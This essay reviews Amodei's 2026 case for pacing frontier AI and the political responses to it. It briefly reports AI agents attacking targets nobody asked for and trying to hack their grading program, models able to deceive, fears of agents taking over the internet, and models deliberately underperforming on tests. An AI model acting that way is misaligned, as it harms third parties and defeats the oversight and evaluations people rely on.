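In 2025 Amodei wrote as if nobody could stop the progress of AI, and hoped that interpretability would catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argues that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, for two reasons. The first is that AI has begun to speed up AI research, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is that the Hugging Face agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

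He proposes three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order: place outside evaluators inside each company, set common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then try to reach agreement with other governments, including China's. Anthropic committed to the first step.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers would have had nothing useful to study. Researchers now have models that can do these things. His case for delay is better than most because he explains what people would learn. But he hopes to gain only "an extra year or two", and in 2025 he expected it to take five to ten years to develop a reliable way to examine models' insides. The extra time might produce better tests and safeguards, but probably not the understanding he asked for that year.

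In reply, President Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Others suspected a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. The Chinese objection has some basis, since Amodei does want to keep advanced chips from China, but a company can have selfish reasons for warning about a real danger.

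A group called Irreplaceable began a campaign in December to halt all frontier AI development. Its director told the Associated Press that a halt would give Congress time to write good laws (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a halt as neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because authoritarian governments might then build the technology first. He suggests legal speed limits instead, to keep AI from fully taking over its own development.

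Similarly, the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require companies to limit either the growth of their models' capabilities or the inputs they use to develop them. Most of the Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, which is later than when Amodei fears a disaster could happen, but the power to order an emergency halt would begin almost at once.

A limit on AI capabilities would require a reliable way to measure them, but some models can deliberately do badly on tests. Inputs such as chips are easier to count, but AI could keep improving even if the number of chips were fixed. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds a year, a company's existing chips could do the work of three times as many after one year. If AI researchers then made those improvements twice as fast, the same chips could do the work of nine times as many after a year.
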